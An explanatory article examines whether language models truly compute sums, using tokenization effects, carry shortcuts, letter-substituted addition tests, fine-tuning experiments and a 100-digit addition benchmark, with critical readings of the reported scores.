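# Do high arithmetic scores show that a language model computes? Tests with changed notation, number length and algebraic form

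## What an arithmetic score measures and how a model produces a sum

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting the next piece of text across very large collections of writing. Their makers do not build in an adding routine, yet most models add fairly well. Researchers have long used sums to test them because a computer can check every answer. An arithmetic score is the share of such problems that a model gets exactly right. A high score may mean that the model has learned how to add or only that the test sums resemble those in its training text, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

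If the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for the digits 0 to 9, the sum 4827 + 3196 = 8023 becomes hray + idce = ruai. The arithmetic is the same, and a patient person with the key could work it out by the school method. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, gave models sums in both forms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, got 99.81% right in digits and 7.51% in letters.

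Researchers call this swap of digits for arbitrary symbols symbolic remapping. Yan and colleagues conclude from the collapse that models add by pattern matching, or producing answers from regularities in familiar inputs. The alternative is rule-based computation, a procedure that gives the right result for any valid operands (the numbers that an operation acts on), whatever their length or notation. The collapse is evidence against rule-based computation, but a model can also fail on unfamiliar notation for reasons that have little to do with adding. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some understanding of how a model produces a sum.

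### Tokens and digit groups

A model does not receive 4827 as a quantity, or even necessarily as four digits. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. One token may hold one digit, up to three digits, or a piece of a word. This splitting, tokenization, differs from one model family to another, and so the same sum reaches different models in different pieces:

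| Grouping | The sum as tokens | Example models |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 4 · 8 · 2 · 7 + 3 · 1 · 9 · 6 = 8 · 0 · 2 · 3 | Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 |
| Threes from the left | 482 · 7 + 319 · 6 = 802 · 3 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 |
| Threes from the right | 4 · 827 + 3 · 196 = 8 · 023 | Trinity Large |

Older models split numbers into tokens irregularly. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe how GPT-3's tokenizer, built from the frequency of character strings, could give 710 its own token but split 711 into pieces. Newer tokenizers split numbers regularly, but developers still disagree about which method is best. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the Qwen models and early Llama models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models use tokens of one to three digits.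 The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes grouping digits in threes from the right, the way people place commas.

For some commercial models, outsiders have to infer how digits are grouped from token counts. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that the count for Claude Opus 4.1 rises by one for every three digits added, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found the same for two Claude models in September 2026. Both take this as a sign that digits are grouped from the left. The counts show groups of three but not the direction of grouping, since a seven-digit number makes three tokens from either end.

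The direction in which the tokenizer groups digits can affect accuracy a good deal. Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with and without commas. Commas force the tokenizer to group from the right, and adding them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, helped GPT-3.5 about as much, so the gain did not come from the familiarity of commas. Most of the accuracy lost with left grouping came from sums whose answer has more digits than either operand, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right when the digits were grouped from the left. In this example, the operands then begin with 830 and 352 and the answer with 118, so the first token of the answer covers different columns from the first tokens of the operands.

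### Carries and the order of writing

The school method adds the digits column by column from the right. When a column reaches ten or more, we carry 1 to the next column on the left. In 4827 + 3196, the units give 7 + 6 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The tens then give 2 + 9 + 1 = 12, the hundreds 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, and the thousands 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

A model writes from left to right, so to answer 4827 + 3196 = 8023 outright, it has to produce the 8 first. That 8 includes a carry from the hundreds, whose digits sum to only 9 and reach 10 only with a carry from the tens. If 3196 is replaced by 3166, the tens no longer carry, and the first digit changes because the answer is 7993. A change in the last digit of one operand can even change every digit of the answer: 4827 + 3172 is 7999, but 4827 + 3173 is 8000. Tokens that hold several digits don't remove the problem. A model that groups digits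 in threes from the left must write 802 first, which is 482 + 319 plus a carry from the units column that it has yet to write.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models use a shortcut to predict carries, looking only one column to the right. If that column sums to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if it sums to 10 or more, there is one. If it sums to 9, as with 8 + 1, the shortcut can only give a guess. The researchers calculate that the shortcut would give the correct first digit for 97.4% of sums of two three-digit numbers. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma-7B scored 97.12% on that digit and Mistral-7B scored 94.60%. Both were least accurate when the middle column summed to 9.

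The match is a little less exact than it looks, because the 97.4% is correct only if the nineteen possible column sums, 0 to 18, are equally likely. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, which lowers the expected figure to 95%. Even so, a method that ignores most of the number scores in the mid-nineties.

### Bare sums, word problems and final answers

Many of the scores that developers publish come from word problems rather than bare sums, and for years the best known set was GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced it as 8,500 grade-school problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. By 2026 it had little use left as a test, because leading models scored above 95%, according to Ni (2026) in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*.

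To solve a word problem, a model has to find the right expression and then compute its value. In one GSM8K item, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the expression is 12 × (50/60) and the answer is $10. A wrong final answer does not show which step failed. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested the two steps separately in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and found that, without written reasoning, the models were better at finding the expression than at computing it.

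The numbers in GSM8K problems are also small. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) found that 94.9% of the values in its questions and answers are below 1,000. They also found that models calculate less accurately inside a word problem than on a bare sum. A GSM8K score is therefore very weak evidence of skill at long addition, and a score on bare number tasks may be weak evidence of skill at word problems. In Ni's tests, Gemini 3 on its minimal thinking setting scored 92.5% on basic number tasks of ordinary length, compared with 76.6% for GPT-5.4. On word problems derived from GSM8K, Gemini 3 scored 26.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 96.8%.

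Even on bare sums, a final-answer score leaves out information. A twenty-digit answer with one wrong digit counts the same as one with every digit wrong. On number tasks with longer inputs than usual, Ni found that GPT-5.4 was exactly right 40.2% of the time, while its digit-by-digit accuracy was 65.2%. More important here, the score doesn't show how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main complaint about benchmarks, because several quite different processes can produce the same correct answer and accuracy alone gives little help in telling which one the model used.

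### Answer modes

How a model produces a sum also depends on the answer mode the tester allows: the answer alone, the answer after written reasoning, or an answer obtained with code.

A language model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike and colleagues explain that such a pass cannot in general carry out a computation whose number of sequential steps grows with the input. This limits a model that must give the answer alone. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the limit because it can read its own earlier steps. It can start with the units, note the carry, move left, and write the final answer only when every column is done. With code, the model writes a short program and a computer does the adding, so the score mostly measures whether the model used the tool and copied the result correctly. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run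 code, they found errors from these two sources.

When Cheng and colleagues let four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters reason in writing, accuracy at computing expressions from GSM8K rose by 58.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy at formulating the problem with letters in place of numbers rose by only 6.7. More reasoning can also lower accuracy. Ni compared minimal and high thinking in Gemini 3. On inputs longer than usual, the high setting raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%, but at ordinary lengths accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%.

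Testers cannot always tell from the visible reply which mode a model used. On the high setting, Gemini 3 used an average of 6,084 thinking tokens and 38 output tokens per request. Bie and colleagues used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer", which limits what the model shows, but the model may still work through the sum beforehand, depending on the settings. Yan and colleagues asked for step-by-step solutions, so their percentages and those of Bie and colleagues are not directly comparable.

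### Recall, heuristics and procedure

Within any of these modes except code, a model could arrive at a correct sum in three ways.

A model could produce a sum by recalling it. If the training text contained "36 + 59 = 95" often enough, the model can reproduce the answer as it would the name of a country's capital.

A model could produce a sum by combining heuristics, partial rules that narrow the answer on some inputs. For 36 + 59, one rule might say that the result is in the nineties and another that it ends in 5. Neither rule adds the numbers, but only 95 satisfies both. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) report this kind of mechanism in Llama3-8B and three other models, on numbers small enough to fit in one token. One unit in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, so it favours the right answer to 226 − 68, which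 is 158. Similar rules narrow the answer less for larger numbers. For 4827 + 3196, "close to 8,000" and "ends in 3" leave 7993, 8003, 8013 and 8023 all possible.

The model could instead follow a general procedure, such as the school method of adding column by column with carries. A general procedure works for operands of any length, including ones that were not in the model's training data.

Researchers have not agreed on how language models produce sums. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that earlier studies of addition offer evidence both that models memorise answers, as in a lookup table, and that they generalise. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a similar split between studies that find structured, algorithm-like procedures inside models and studies that find heuristics.

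Plain recall cannot explain correct sums of long numbers, because there are far too many possible pairs for the training text to contain. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ twenty-digit numbers, which make roughly 10⁴⁰ pairs of operands. Even if a training text held 10¹⁵ tokens and every token were somehow a different complete worked sum, it would cover about one pair in 10²⁵. Treating A + B and B + A as a single fact only halves the number of pairs.

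A large model could plausibly memorise small sums. The numbers from 0 to 99 form only 10,000 pairs, and the three-digit numbers form 810,000. Yan and colleagues chose two-number addition partly because it has too many possible inputs to memorise. That is true of most of their test, which uses numbers up to 2⁶⁴, but they also included every pair from 0 to 99. A model could also recall answers to published word problems, because its training data may have included the questions and answers, which researchers call contamination.

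Long addition still involves some recall. The school method relies on a memorised table of a hundred digit sums, and a model with three-digit tokens could in principle store a table of a million. But these tables do not handle carrying between digits or tokens. For twenty-digit sums, the question is therefore whether a model has a procedure for carries or a set of heuristics that usually gets them right.

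### What a score predicts

The distinction matters because people use a score to predict how a model will do on untested inputs, and how far that prediction holds depends on the method the model used to produce its answers.

Suppose a model adds each column correctly but decides whether to carry into it by looking only at the column to its right, and guesses at random when that column sums to 9. It would get about 95% of random two-digit sums right. A twenty-digit sum has nineteen columns where it may have to guess, so it would get only about 38% of those right (0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38). A model that carries correctly would do nearly as well at twenty digits as at two, though occasional slips would also add up over a long sum. On a short test the two models would have similar scores. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, class such cases as robustness failures,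 in which performance looks adequate but is unstable.

Skill at addition is a much less reliable predictor of mathematical ability in general. Every model that Bie and colleagues tested without code lost accuracy as the numbers grew, yet they point out that systems of the same generation had won medals at international mathematics competitions and helped to solve open research problems. People always learn to add before they reach research mathematics, but models do not follow that order. By 2026 they were proving research-level theorems. That work seldom requires adding two fifty-digit numbers in one go, and a model that can run code can use it for such sums.

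## A three-part test of addition, and what it found

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 99.81% to 7.51% was one result of a larger test that Yan and colleagues presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They wanted to know whether language models add by a rule, so they first worked out how a model that did would behave.

### The three predictions

Yan and colleagues make three predictions about a model that adds by a rule:

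- Its accuracy never rises as the numbers get longer. A perfect adder would be equally accurate at every length, and one that slips now and then, as people do, would get worse as the columns multiply. Neither should do better on nine-digit numbers than on five-digit ones.
- Its accuracy survives symbolic remapping. The school method doesn't depend on the shapes of the digits, so a model that has learned it should show notation invariance, or equal accuracy when the same numbers appear in different symbols.
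- Its accuracy does not depend on the order of the operands. Since A + B = B + A, a model that solves 4827 + 3196 should also solve 3196 + 4827.

A model could meet all three predictions and still lack a rule that covers every number. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, illustrate the problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their answers fit ordinary addition, but they fit equally well with "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Testing larger numbers would rule out this version of quus, but not one that departs from addition only above the numbers tested.

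Failing a prediction isn't decisive either, because it matters whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. Barman and colleagues expect a system that follows a rule to cope with unfamiliar inputs, or at least to lose accuracy gradually because of limits such as memory. They take a sudden collapse as the sign that a system isn't following a rule.

### The sums and the prompts

The test consists of 100,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 up to 2⁶⁴, a twenty-digit number. The sums form 50,000 pairs, each with the same two numbers in opposite orders. Most models answered every sum ten times. To save money, Yan and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and a few others only once, on part of the data.

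For sums in digits, they used a prompt of a few lines that told the model to think step by step and put its final answer in a box. For sums in letters, they used a much longer one. It introduces ten letters, lists the sum of every pair of letters (55 entries), sets out the steps of column addition with carries, and works through two examples. The letters correspond to the digits like this:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
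|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | u | d | a | i | h | v | e | y | r | c |

The prompt does not include this key, so a model has to either add using only the list of letter sums or infer from entries such as d + d = a that d is 1 and a is 2.

One of the two worked examples is dcce + dae = adaa, which is 1996 + 126 = 2122 in digits. By hand, it goes as follows:

| Column | Letters to add | Result | Write | Carry | In digits |
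|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | e + e | da | a | d | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Tens | c + a + d | da | a | d | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 |
| Hundreds | c + d + d | dd | d | d | 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 |
| Thousands | d + d | a | a | none | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The tens column takes an extra step because the list gives c + a = dd but has no entry for adding the carried d to dd. We have to add the carried d to the right-hand d, which gives a, and keep the left-hand d, so the result is da. The list also contains each pair in one order only, so to find a + c we have to know that it equals c + a. Each step is easy, but a sum of two twenty-digit numbers takes between twenty and thirty-nine look-ups, and one mistake makes the answer wrong.

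### Accuracy in digits and in letters

Every model that took both versions did much worse in letters. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and these are some of their scores, as percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Model | In digits | In letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81 | 7.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental, with thinking) | 99.16 | 55.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92 | 16.14 |
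| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.07 | 5.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 94.88 | 14.21 |
| GPT-4o | 93.39 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.63 | 4.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.19 | 27.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.23 | 10.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.34 | 0.57 |

Yan and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy falls to 7.5% or less when sums are written in letters. That is roughly Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but at least eight models scored above 9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half of the sums right. A model that got each column right 94% of the time would get about 54% of ten-column sums right, so Gemini's result looks more like a procedure carried out with occasional mistakes than the lack of one.

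The two models with "Distill" in their names are Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the written reasoning of its R1 model. The 70B version scored nearly seven times as high in letters as the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, although it did slightly worse in digits. The 8B version scored nineteen times as high as Llama 3.1 8B. This training more likely made the models better at working through a list of look-ups step by step than taught them a rule for adding, because a rule should have sharply raised their scores in digits too. Thinking made little difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash, though, which scored 9.25% in letters without it and 10.81% with it.

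Yan and colleagues also had another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, grade the written solutions to check whether the models got the individual columns and carries right. These grades are hard to trust. On sums written in letters, Phi-4 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro's column additions only 19.80% of the time, though 55.99% of the final answers were correct. A model is very unlikely to get a long sum right if its columns are wrong, so Phi-4 must often have misjudged the working or not found it. The same gap appears on sums written in digits, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.81% of the answers right but scored 81.78% for its columns.

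Smaller trials with subtraction and multiplication gave similar results, though the scores in digits were lower than for addition. Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.88% of subtractions and 17.29% of multiplications when they were written in digits, and almost none of either when they were written in letters.

### Accuracy by length

According to Yan and colleagues, accuracy on sums written in digits drops for numbers of four to six digits, then recovers for numbers of eight to ten. They see this as evidence that models rely on heuristics for particular lengths, since a system that added, even imperfectly, would not improve as the numbers got longer.

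Their scores for each length hardly show a rebound. Qwen2.5-7B got 99.45% of one-digit sums right, 89.29% at six digits and 79.18% at nine. It then stayed near 79% up to thirteen digits and fell to 51.50% at nineteen. The only sizable rise is at the end, to 57.73% at twenty digits, possibly because every twenty-digit number below 2⁶⁴ begins with 1, which makes the first column easier. In models that group digits into longer tokens, accuracy could also rise where a length happens to suit the grouping. We would expect this curve from an adder that makes more mistakes on longer sums, and it agrees with the steady losses that Bie and colleagues found in newer models.

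Yan and colleagues also put the sums into short stories, and Qwen2.5-7B's score at eight digits rose from 83.74% to 95.09%. But Shrestha and colleagues found that models calculate less accurately inside a word problem, so the wording of the story probably matters.

In letters, accuracy falls much faster with length. One set of scores for Qwen2.5-7B follows a simple formula closely. If a model gets each column right with probability 0.75, it gets a sum with n columns right with probability 0.75ⁿ. The last column of this table applies the formula to the middle of each range:

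| Digits per number | In digits (%) | In letters (%) | 0.75ⁿ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.13 | 55.43 | 56 |
| 4–6 | 78.97 | 24.33 | 24 |
| 7–9 | 73.63 | 9.37 | 10 |
| 10–12 | 72.30 | 3.73 | 4.2 |
| 13–16 | 68.43 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| 18–20 | 60.17 | 0.43 | 0.4 |

Accuracy falls gradually as the numbers get longer. The model seems to carry out the same steps at every length and to make a mistake in about one column out of four. It can't have recalled these answers as letter strings, because its training data would hardly have included sums in this code.

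Yan and colleagues also report quite different scores for the same model. In another table, Qwen2.5-7B gets 99.33% of the shortest sums right in digits, rather than 85.13%, and 29.11% in letters, rather than 55.43%. Its accuracy in letters then falls sharply, to 0.07% at four to six digits and zero beyond that.

The overall score of 0.58% in letters fits only the set of scores that drops sharply. For the set that falls gradually to produce it, about nine in ten of the sums would need to have eighteen to twenty digits, and the model's overall score in digits would then be about 60%, not 83%. The two sets of scores therefore probably come from different prompts or different samples of sums. The model solved a quarter of the four- to six-digit sums in letters under one set of conditions and fewer than one in a thousand under the other.

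Long sums dominate the overall score, so a model can score near zero overall and still have a fair amount of skill at short sums. If the model solved 29.11% of the shortest sums, these made up at most 2% of the problems behind its average of 0.58%. That share is surprisingly small for data that include every pair from 0 to 99.

The conflict between the tables affects another experiment in which Yan and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to write down its running total after each step. They report that this lowered its accuracy on the shortest sums written in letters from 55.43% to 29.30%. But the other table gives 29.11% for the ordinary letter prompt, so writing down the total may have made no difference.

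### Supplying the rules

If a model adds by a rule, reminding it of the rule should not lower its performance. Yan and colleagues tested this in ordinary digits on six small Llama and Qwen models. Their prompt told the model to work from right to left and carry when a column exceeds 9, and it included two worked examples. Two other prompts used examples of other lengths. They conclude that the rules consistently lowered performance, and they give the drop as 29.49% in their abstract.

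That figure describes one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and seems to come from Phi-4's grades for carrying, not from final answers. Qwen2.5-7B's grade was 74.49% without the rules. With the three rule prompts, it was 38.28%, 55.08% and 41.54%, or about 45% on average. That is a fall of about 29.5 percentage points, or 40% of the starting grade.

*Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, also reported that rules lowered performance by 81.2% on average. The published version's conclusion keeps the number but changes "on average" to "up to". Neither description fits the published grades. The largest drop was in Qwen1.5-7B's grade for carrying, from 47.44% to 3.09%, which is 44 percentage points or 93% of the starting grade.

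The harm was also inconsistent. Llama 3.2 11B's grade for carrying rose from 17.35% to 19.70% with one of the rule prompts, and Llama 3 8B's rose slightly with another. Yan and colleagues also told the models to explain addition in their own words before adding. They describe the results as close to those without rules, which is fair for most of the models. Three of the six improved, but Qwen1.5-7B fell from 47.44% to 7.51%.

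The rule prompt may also have hurt the models through the layout of its examples rather than through the rule itself. The first example correctly works out the columns of 1996 + 126, then reassembles the answer as 2 × 1000 + 1 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1. A model that copied this layout for a nineteen-digit sum would have to write out nineteen products, most of them very long, and add them all up, which is harder than the original problem. The experiment does show that these prompts hurt the Qwen models, but a fair test of whether models can use a rule would need examples whose layout still works for long numbers.

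### Training on sums

Yan and colleagues then tried to teach the rule by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on sums in digits or on sums in letters, and tested it on both. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct solutions. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour correct solutions over incorrect ones. They also combined the two methods. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

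| Training | In digits | In letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00 | 0.58 |
| Digits, supervised | 97.17 | 0.00 |
| Digits, DPO | 95.32 | 0.37 |
| Digits, combined | 96.95 | 0.28 |
| Letters, supervised | 0.00 | 30.66 |
| Letters, DPO | 50.73 | 24.10 |
| Letters, combined | 12.32 | 2.85 |

Training on digits made the model much better at sums written in digits but no better at sums written in letters. This is probably the most informative result of the fine-tuning experiments. If the training had improved a general procedure for carrying, and the model could use that procedure with letters, it should have become at least somewhat better at sums written in letters too.

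Yan and colleagues also conclude that methods based on preferences transfer better to letters than supervised training does. They base this on scores of 0.37% and 0.00% respectively, both lower than the 0.58% the model scored before any training. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, was also twenty times as high for supervised training as for DPO. That difference alone could explain why supervised training on letters eliminated the model's accuracy in digits while DPO left it at 50.73%.

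A model that solved 83% of sums in digits is unlikely to have lost all knowledge of addition after one round of training on letters. It may have scored zero because it answered in letters, or followed the letter layout where that layout no longer applied. The zero in the opposite direction could have a similar cause.

After supervised training on letters, the model's accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer. It solved 96.85% of sums with one to three letters per number, 69.41% with four to six, 23.13% with seven to nine, and 1.21% with ten to twelve. A constant error rate per column cannot explain this drop. At the rate for short sums, the model would have solved about 84% of sums with eleven columns. When trained the same way on digits, it solved 96.55% of sums with ten to twelve digits.

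### Why a model might add in digits and fail in letters

A model could fail because of how the tokenizer splits the letters. Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token, but it tokenizes a number written in letters as ordinary text. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* explains that this method aims at compression and suits numerals badly. The ten letters can also spell common words, such as "very" (5687), "year" (7628) and "each" (6294). A tokenizer may keep one such string whole but split the string beneath it into several pieces, so the model has to work out which letters share a column. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on the characters within words, found that models locate a character less accurately when it is in a longer token.

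Tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues also replaced digits with other digits, for instance by exchanging 0 and 1. Each digit is still its own token, yet Qwen2.5-7B did far worse than with letters, solving 1.30% of the shortest sums and none of the longer ones. Yan and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model relies on familiar patterns. It is at least evidence of interference, since the model has to ignore the usual meaning of every digit it reads. A model with a sound procedure for ordinary digits could also fail this way if it applied the procedure to the digits as written.

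The letter prompt is many times longer than the digit prompt, so the two differ in more than their symbols. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites research in which accuracy fell as the input grew longer, even when the added text was only blank space. Still, length alone seems unlikely to lower a model's score by ninety percentage points. The rule prompt in digits is a closer comparison because it contains the same two worked examples, written in digits. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's grade for carrying was 38.28%, compared with 0.13% in letters. The prompt may therefore account for part of the gap in this model, but most of it remains.

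The amount of work is probably more important. To add in letters, the model has to find an entry in a list, combine it with a carry, and repeat this for every column. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a similar task, in which models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running sum. The models did each part accurately on its own but failed when they had to combine the two over many turns. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures to carry out and found that accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower on average with 95 steps than with 5. A model can therefore fail on a long sum even when it is given every step and can perform each one well.

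Two of the models in Yan and colleagues' test could add with arbitrary symbols when the sums were short and they had a key. In *Semantic Deception*, researchers gave models sums of three- to five-digit numbers in which a meaningless string of letters replaced each digit. GPT-4o solved 94% of them and DeepSeek-V3 solved 100%, compared with 9.59% and 16.14% in Yan and colleagues' test. The numbers were shorter, spaces separated the symbols, and the prompt included a key to the digits, so the models could translate the sum, add in the usual way and answer in digits. The experiment used only five different sums, with ten attempts at each, so its scores are imprecise, but a gap of more than 80 points is far too large to blame on the small sample.

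This makes failure with letters weaker evidence that models add digits by pattern matching. A pocket calculator adds by a rule, yet it would score zero with letters. A language model might likewise have a procedure that works for any number in digits but be unable to apply it to a long string of letters. The comparison is limited because these models, unlike a calculator, can read instructions, and most failed even when given the full list of sums and the steps. Their failure shows a real weakness in carrying out an unfamiliar procedure over many steps, but it doesn't establish how they add in digits.

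The large drop is well supported. It appears in every model tested on both versions, from at least six developers, and the problems with the prompts and tables are far too small to explain it. As of early 2025, these models did not have notation invariance on long sums, and fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on digits did not produce any. The evidence from operand order is also sound, because some small models solved a sum in one order and failed it in the other for up to a fifth of the pairs. The evidence is much weaker for the rebound with length, the general harm from rules and the advantage of DPO.

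## Testing with longer numbers

Yan and colleagues tested sums of up to twenty digits, which the best models of early 2025 solved almost without error in ordinary digits. Such models can fail on longer sums even when the notation and the rule stay the same. A long wrong answer is also more informative than a short one, because a tester can see which column went wrong first and by how much.

### How to run the test

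The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the answer mode and report it with the result.
2. Draw the same number of sums at every length. Numbers drawn evenly from zero up to a maximum such as 999,999 won't do, because nine in ten of them have the maximum number of digits.
3. Plot the accuracy at each length before smoothing the curve, since an average over neighbouring lengths can hide a regular pattern.
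4. Classify the wrong answers, starting from the leftmost wrong digit.

With a hundred sums per length, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a gap between two neighbouring lengths means little unless it recurs at other lengths. Random sums also rarely contain long chains of carries, so a tester who wants such chains has to construct them. The two digits in a column add up to 9 one time in ten, and such a column passes along any carry it receives. A row of five such columns starts at a given place only once in 100,000 sums.

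### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues at Google published a test of this kind in February 2026. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code. They prompted the models to give only the answer, and none of the several other prompts they tried gave significantly better accuracy.

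Bie and colleagues graded leniently. They removed commas and graded whichever string of digits in the reply was closest to the correct sum, so a reply that gave the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one still counted as correct. However, an answer written with a space, such as "1 234", counted as wrong.

The accuracy of every model without code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at twenty digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Most of the errors were of two kinds.

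In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but if the second number is shifted one place to the right, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match a sum in which one number is shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this check about once in 50,000 tries.

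The other common mistake involves borderline carries, which Bie and colleagues call close carries. A carry is borderline when a column totals 9 or 10, including anything carried into it. The researchers count a borderline-carry error when the leftmost wrong digit of an answer is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or when the digit is one too low and that column totals 10. In 4827 + 3196, the hundreds total 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, so answering 7023 instead of 8023 would be such an error.

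Together, the two classes cover these shares of each model's errors:

| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors in the two classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were borderline carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also gave runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

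Misalignment errors are good evidence that a model works through the digits. An answer that matches a shifted sum for six digits is a correct addition of digits from the wrong columns. Recall wouldn't produce it, and a rough estimate should have prevented it, since 5679006 is more than eight times too large. The size of the shift also fits this reading, because the usual slip was one token wide, which is one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models and three for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o.

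Borderline-carry errors are harder to interpret because the class includes two kinds of column. In a little over half of these columns, the digits sum to 9, so whether the column carries depends on the digits further right. In the rest, the digits sum to 8 and receive a carry, or sum to 10 and receive none, so the column's own digits determine whether it carries. A model that looks only one column ahead, as Baeumel and colleagues propose, could not reliably get the first kind right but should never fail on the second. Tests for that shortcut should therefore count the two kinds separately.

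Bie and colleagues reasonably conclude that current models have not found a reliable way to add and fall back on error-prone strategies. But such strategies can still be general, and the misalignments suggest that part of the procedure is sound even when the model applies it in the wrong place.

### Why GPT-5 does better at lengths divisible by three

GPT-5 is more accurate when the number of digits is a multiple of three, such as 96 or 99, than at the lengths in between, and the difference is clearest among the longer numbers. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a 99-digit number becomes 33 three-digit tokens, while a 100-digit number has an extra token with only one digit.

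The short last token is probably the cause. The two numbers in each sum have the same length, so their tokens always line up. The answer is one digit longer in about 60% of random sums, which misaligns its tokens with theirs, but this happens about equally often at every length beyond the shortest. Only the presence of a short token follows a cycle of three. A model that adds token by token has to carry from a full token when the sum reaches 1,000 but from a short one when it reaches 10 or 100, and it may confuse the two.

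The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 showed the same cycle. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit per token, did not show it, but they tended to misalign numbers more often overall. Long tokens may therefore help on balance, and the problem may come from mixing tokens of different lengths.

This result weakens the premise that a rule-following system's accuracy can never rise with length. A model could apply one procedure at every length but make more errors on short tokens, and so be more accurate at 99 digits than at 98. A rise in accuracy is evidence against rule-following only if it persists among lengths with the same remainder after division by three, or when separators force the same grouping at every length. The fall and recovery that Yan and colleagues report would need this check in any model with three-digit tokens.

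The problem was more severe in older models. With digits grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 failed most of Singh and Strouse's sums whose answer was longer than either operand. In every failure except a few malformed answers, the model got the first three-digit token right and then began the second token with a wrong digit.

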